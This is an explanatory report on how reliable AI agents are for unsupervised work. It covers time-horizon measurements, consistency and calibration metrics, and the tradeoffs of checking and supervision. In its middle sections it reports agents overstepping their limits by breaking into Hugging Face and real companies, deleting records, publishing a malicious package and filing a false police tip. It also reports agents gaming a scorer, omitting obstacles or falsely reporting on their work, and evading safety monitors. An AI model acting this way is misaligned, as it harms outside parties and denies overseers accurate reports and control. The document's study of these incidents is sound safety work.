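| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4 hours) | 49 minutes (21 to 105 minutes) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6 hours) | 66 minutes (32 to 132 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6 hours) | 70 minutes (27 to 170 minutes) |

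Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. This could mean that capability grew faster than reliability, but the confidence intervals are so wide that it could also be chance. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. In May it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual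 difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

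METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

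### The constant-hazard model

Most unsupervised work needs a success rate well above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this horizon.

Ord's model borrows the idea of a hazard rate from the study of survival. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, as long as it hasn't already failed. Long tasks have more steps at which the attempt can end, so success declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T as its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

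horizon at p = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% could therefore do ten-minute tasks 99% of the time. A 69-fold increase takes about six doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

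METR's data don't fit a constant hazard well. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR's 2025 paper found it to be four to six times shorter. For the three models above, the ratios are 6.0, 5.4 and 10.3. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than they would under a constant hazard.

The results at 99% depend heavily on the choice of curve. The last column below extends METR's fitted curve to 99%, which METR doesn't do.

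| Model | 99% horizon with a constant hazard | 99% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 minutes | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 minutes | 81 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

On METR's curve, the model with the longest 50% horizon has the shortest 99% horizon. This ranking is implausible, probably because results around 50% and 80% contain very little information about 99%. One sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon is a reasonable first guess at the 99% horizon, though it is probably too long. It doesn't replace testing an agent on hundreds of short tasks of the kind it will do.

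### Whether the danger falls as a task goes on

In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, writing that agents "probably don't have" one and that their hazard falls as a task goes on. Other analysts had already reached the same view by fitting Weibull curves, which raise t/T in the formula to a power. The hazard is constant if the power is 1 and falls over time if it is lower. One such fit gave powers between 0.6 and 0.9 for current models and about 0.37 for people. If this view were right, an agent that had got through the first hours of a long job without failing would deserve more trust for the rest of it.

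Zhao shows that the curves can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within every task. Its combined 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is within the range METR found. The average hazard appears to decline only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

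Repeated runs also test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed in all four runs of one task as to succeed once at an equally difficult task that is four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one, however much the tasks vary in difficulty, provided the variation is the same at every length. In METR's data it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

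But the calculation also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and in Zhao's experiments first steps got harder when the task was longer. Testers can't separate these possibilities if they record results only at the end of each task. They would have to check the agent's work at fixed points along the way. Until they do, a few good hours at the start of a job are weak evidence that the agent can be left unsupervised for the rest.

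### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the team measured | Main finding |
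|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task had the same outcome, took similar actions and cost about the same | Low across all models |
| Robustness | Whether success survived tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Good against failures and format changes, uneven against rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results | Better on average, but still poor at picking out failures in open-ended tasks |
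| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how serious that was | Fewer violations in recent models, though a few severe ones remained |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other set was the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

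Agents coped well when the team made tools fail 20% of the time, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. The most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The team left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

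The finding that reliability lags behind capability depends partly on how consistency is defined. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It is also 1 if the agent always fails. If an older model never solves a hard task and a newer one solves it half the time, the score therefore falls from 1 to 0, even though the newer model is better at the task.

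This definition is useful for telling whether an agent's behaviour is repeatable, but most operators want to know how likely the agent is to get the job right every time. Pass^k measures that, and it rises with accuracy. If an agent's success rate on each task improves from 50% to 90%, its chance of eight successes in a row rises from 0.4% to 43%.

METR's 2025 paper also reports a more favourable result. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, which is practically the same rate. METR expects the same trend at higher success rates. On this evidence, reliability improves as fast as capability, but agents become reliable at a task some time after they can first do it, and the delay is longer when the task requires more reliability.

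Both accounts can be true, because they measure different things on different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. One of the benchmarks has only 26 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate the large improvements of autumn 2026. Still, the weakness against reworded requests matters in practice whichever definition one prefers, since users won't phrase their requests the way a benchmark does.

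### Results on real work

Real work often lacks the clear instructions and complete materials that benchmark tasks usually provide, and a result that passes an automatic test may still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) put those two models roughly level on an index of general capability.

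Some of the other half of Fable 5.2's changes may have worked, because a maintainer may reject working code that is hard to read or doesn't suit the project. But if nobody reviews the changes, the project accumulates such code along with actual errors. METR similarly found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents might have completed some of these changes alone, since some of the human contributions may have been small, and engineers might step in to save time or because company rules require it. Still, one of the most capable AI companies was letting agents make only about one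 change in eight without such help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A manager deciding which work to hand over would learn very little from an average of these results.

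*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the OpenAI and Google data with METR's trend. Naam extrapolated the trend using a general capability index and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

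The fairer comparison uses the same models on both sides, which lowers the ratios to 33 and 41. Even these compare real work with an extrapolated score. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If one short task in five can't be done as described, no agent will reach 80% success at any task length.

OpenAI's own numbers suggest that something like this is happening. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, one that completed 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete only 1% to 11% of tasks lasting two to four hours. If the 46% comes from the same kind of work, length explains only part of the failures, and many short tasks must be failing for other reasons, such as missing background knowledge or unclear instructions. A model with a longer time horizon may fail at those too. Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons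 overstate how reliably agents do real work, but the gap doesn't show that agents can do only 12 minutes of it.

Tasks without an automatic check are even harder. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reported that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a program can score each attempt. They can't score research directions this way, and operators have the same difficulty when they want to check an agent's choice of direction.

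### Failures that nobody notices

When an agent stops and reports that a file is missing, its user can supply the file. In a silent failure, the agent instead reports success or doesn't mention the problem. For unsupervised use, silent failures can matter more than the success rate. Suppose one agent completes 95% of its tasks and never reports a failure, while another completes 90% and reports nine out of ten of its failures. The first leaves five unnoticed failures in every 100 tasks, and the second leaves one.

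Newer models don't always improve in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests the models can often identify the obstacle but leave it out of the report, which should be easier to correct than a failure to notice it. A company that runs the same models in its own software would need to write similar instructions to get this benefit.

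Overconfidence has a similar effect, and Claude Opus 5 also makes overconfident claims. An agent that has done the work and reported every obstacle may still state a guess as if it had checked it. A person reading the report might ask for evidence, but another program, or the agent itself at a later step, will usually treat the guess as a fact.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished, how sure it was of the result, to test whether confidence predicts success. They distinguished calibration from discrimination. Calibration is whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether it states higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and states 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't help anyone decide which results to check.

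Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models. An operator could therefore use such a model's stated confidence to estimate how many of its results are wrong, but would need another way to find them. Asking the agent whether it is sure is the least effective safeguard on open-ended tasks, which are also the hardest to check with a program.

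## Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can understand its task, work on it competently and still overreach. METR (2026) grades such incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and separately by how deceptive it was. A more capable agent makes fewer ordinary errors, but its overreach can be worse because it can get past more obstacles. Defences against prompt injection don't help because there is no planted text to detect.

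### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice program and submit a secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but one of them set up a message board that the others could reach. METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents used the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

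The investigators examined the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. The agent that started the board had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained this way, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

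The agents were well organised. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that founded the board passed its work to another agent when its computing budget was running out. The second agent, which had a larger budget, then assigned jobs to the rest. But the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description.

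An unreleased OpenAI model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5%. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI says that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigation therefore describes that week well but can't show how unusual it was.

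### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the exercises online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

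| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database | PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run timed out while the model was preparing another |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Four separate runs attacked the same company |
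| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | The model stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the incident months later |

The UK's AISI reported another incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. In its test, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

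### Government websites

Some cases occurred outside hacking exercises. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the break-ins.

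In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

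| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August |
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Before the model's release on 9 June | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | The government learned of it in September |
| Hugging Face | From 8 July | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
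| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later |

These delays are long for companies that keep detailed records of what their agents do. They are partly due to the number of records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as severe, but such a search can only find damage that an agent has already done.

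### Training that rewards finishing

The most natural explanation for overreach is that training rewards agents for completing tasks. In reinforcement learning, a program scores an agent's attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the program checks only the result, an agent that ignores a limit scores as well as one that respects it, and scores better when the task can't be completed within the limit.

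The Hugging Face agents behaved much as this explanation predicts. They attacked an outside company to pass a test, and many had no legitimate way to pass it. The investigators estimated that agents could not exploit 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's programs in the intended way. The explanation fits less well with agents recruiting others to end their runs deliberately so that the group could learn about the scorer, since this did nothing for the volunteers' own scores. Agents that already expected disqualification may have judged that they had nothing to lose, but that is a guess.

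Anthropic looked for a cause in its own training and found no single one. It looked for biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and found it in training transcripts. If the rewards were teaching this, it should have become more common as training went on, but it did not. Adding exercises meant to teach good behaviour reduced it. There is strong evidence that agents overreach to finish their tasks, but only circumstantial evidence so far that rewards for finishing taught them to do so. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations into how training produces the motives behind such incidents.

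An agent's recent work also seems to make it more likely to continue. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one more step followed the reminder, and in 40% when three did. It never stopped without a reminder. All these figures are multiples of 5%, so there may have been only about 20 replays of each kind, but the decline is large. A rule that an operator states only at the start of a ten-hour job may have little influence by the end.

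### Doubt that the surroundings are real

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation, at least for Mythos 5, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

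Anthropic changed its view after several experiments. In one, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

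In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often.

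When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Mythos 5 therefore took real harm into account, but it treated any remaining doubt about whether the system was live as permission to go ahead. An operator can reduce that doubt by stating plainly that a system is live. The replays all came from a single incident, and another model imitated the responses of the outside world, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

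The other models behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't, then corrected itself and stopped. But in most replays from the same point it continued its attack, so stopping was not its typical behaviour.

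### Narrow readings of the rules

None of the four prompts stated which systems the models could attack. Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is good evidence that the unclear limit contributed to the attack, and it suggests that operators can prevent some overreach by writing down what is out of bounds.

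The Opus 4.7 case is close to an ordinary error, because attacking the company would have been the task if the company had been part of the exercise. But the model almost never questioned that assumption, although the possible harm was serious and checking would have taken little effort. Mythos 5's behavior is a clearer case of overreach, because its actions barely changed when the evidence against its assumption became strong.

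Clearer rules would not have prevented all of this behavior. In some cases on real websites, the agent worked around restrictions it met. It seems to have treated them as technical obstacles rather than as signs that somebody didn't want it there. A person who finds a locked door usually understands, without being told, that the owner wants people kept out. An operator can't list every such restriction for an agent in advance.

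### How often it happens

The best published base rate for agents going beyond their instructions comes from Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use its models. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain access to a service illegitimately. Together these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. In every case the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of malicious intent or of attempts to evade oversight.

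That rate is low, but it still allows up to 1,000 cases in ten million completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and one agent job can take many. If each job took 100 completions, ten million completions would make up 100,000 jobs, and 1,000 cases, each in a different job, would affect 1% of them. Most of these cases would probably be minor. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or 20 in ten million.

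These figures include only what the monitors caught. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation is least reliable when the agent has reasoned its way to a false conclusion. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because they concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

How often agents overreach also depends heavily on the situation, which an average over all uses doesn't show. TechSpot reported that in July Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. An agent that often runs into locked accounts and missing permissions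 could therefore overreach far more than the average suggests, while one that is rarely blocked may do so very rarely.

In the same rebuilt exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. AISI also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model it tested. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writes more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

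METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documents dozens of incidents of overreach across the major developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents that they used internally.

### How serious the incidents were

The developers' more reassuring reading, which has some merit, is that the incidents did little damage and partly resulted from mistakes in the test setup. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to inspect them. It also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In a letter to Congress, the company called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the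 company later backed away from this view, and its September assessment calls the incidents serious and the behaviour misaligned.

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not what they did there. AISI's test had no such fault, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The damage was also not small for the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck. That seems fair, since PyPI packages often reach ordinary users as well as security firms. Operators make configuration mistakes too, so an agent that behaves well only when every safeguard works is poorly suited to unsupervised use.

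In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that their known faults would do limited harm, and that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe.

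METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

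The agreement that the risk is "low" is less reassuring than it sounds. If the models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough, the reassurance weakens with each stronger model, and Anthropic has released several since July. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An operator also can't conclude much from a low risk of catastrophe about more ordinary dangers, such as deleted records or a breached portal.

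### What the companies changed

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These steps protect outsiders during training and testing, but they don't make the agents more careful, and customers will continue to connect their agents to the internet.

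Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, set out better isolation, closer monitoring and stricter requirements for testing partners. The company's pre-release tests now also include exercises with no permitted solution. In its replays, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Fable 5's classifiers for hacking would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and auto mode would have blocked two of them.

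Outside investigators also have better access now. In September Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto their published analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report.

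OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything its most capable models do internally, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. It also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

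## What unsupervised use requires

Agents will keep making mistakes, overreaching and falling for some attacks, so an operator who waits for one that never fails will wait indefinitely. Whether an agent is reliable enough to work alone depends on how much harm its failures would do and how many of them a check would catch.

### When checking pays for itself

Suppose an agent fails at a task with probability p, and each failure costs L. A checker who looks at the result before it takes effect catches a share q of the failures. Each check costs c, which includes delays and any good work the checker wrongly stops. Without checks, the operator loses p × L per task on average. With checks, the average cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

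p × q × L > c

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of failures. If a failure costs $100, skipping the check saves money on average when the agent fails on less than 6.25% of tasks. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent has to fail on less than 0.0625% of tasks, or fewer than one in 1,600.

The lower rate is much harder to demonstrate. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 48 independent tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 6.25%, and about 4,800 to show that it is below 0.0625%. If one task fails, the second number rises from 4,800 to about 7,600. Someone also has to judge whether each task went well, and if that person misses a fifth of failures, the operator needs about 6,000 tasks with no detected failures instead of 4,800.

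The inequality shows only whether a particular check is worth its cost. An agent that fails 2% of the time at $10,000 a failure loses an average of $200 per task without the check and $45 with it. If the agent saves $20 of labour per task, it isn't worth using with or without the check.

### Where the test needs correcting

Averages are a poor guide to harm that nobody can undo. The formula gives a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million the same weight as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company would survive only the second. When an action is reversible, L is the cost of noticing and undoing it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a 2025 case in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it. Because the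 data could be restored, the loss was much smaller than it first appeared.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 companies run the same agent, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per day of a $10,000 failure. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day. If they share a cause, such as a faulty update, nothing happens for years and then all 10,000 companies fail at once, losing $100 million together. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases, but the developer and any insurer face very different risks. A shared fault may also go undetected through all 4,800 test tasks, and the count has to restart from zero with each new version of the model.

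The loss also grows until somebody notices the error. An agent that puts the same $100 error into 50 invoices a day costs its operator $5,000 if someone spots the problem the next day and $300,000 if it takes two months. The false police tip took about two months to come to light. L should therefore include the loss from every repetition before the likely date of discovery.

Attackers change the calculation most, because they make failure more likely when there is more to lose. An agent's chance of misreading an invoice has little to do with how much money is in the account, but attackers look for accounts with more money and put more effort into them. If the probability of failure rises in proportion to the possible loss, a target worth ten times as much has a hundred times the expected loss. A clean record on ordinary tasks doesn't measure this risk. For an agent that reads strangers' text,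 it is safer to assume that an attack will eventually work and to calculate what the hijacked agent could do with its permissions.

### Degrees of supervision

| Degree | What a person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Approves each action before the agent takes it | It is slow, and attention fades |
| Approval of risky steps | Approves only actions such as payments and deletions | Someone has to predict which steps are risky |
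| Review afterwards | Reads all the work once it has taken effect | It comes too late for irreversible harm |
| Sampling | Reads a fraction of the work afterwards | Rare faults usually escape |
| None | Acts only if someone complains | Harm that nobody complains about continues |

The last three rows all count as unsupervised use, but they differ widely in how long a fault can last. Sampling is mainly useful against faults that recur. If a reviewer reads a random 10% of an agent's work and recognises every fault, a fault has to occur 29 times before the reviewer has a 95% chance of having seen it at least once.

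### How well people supervise

Requiring approval for every step makes an agent safer only if people read what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

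Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

Auto mode, in which a safety classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so q would be about 5% for a person who reviews every step after the classifier. If a check costs $5 and the loss is $10,000, that extra review would pay for itself only if at least about 1% of the remaining commands were dangerous.

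The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer protecting a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. But the gap is large, and the 80% in the worked example now looks too high for routine approvals.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the mode may not explain the difference.

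In March the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which agents had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

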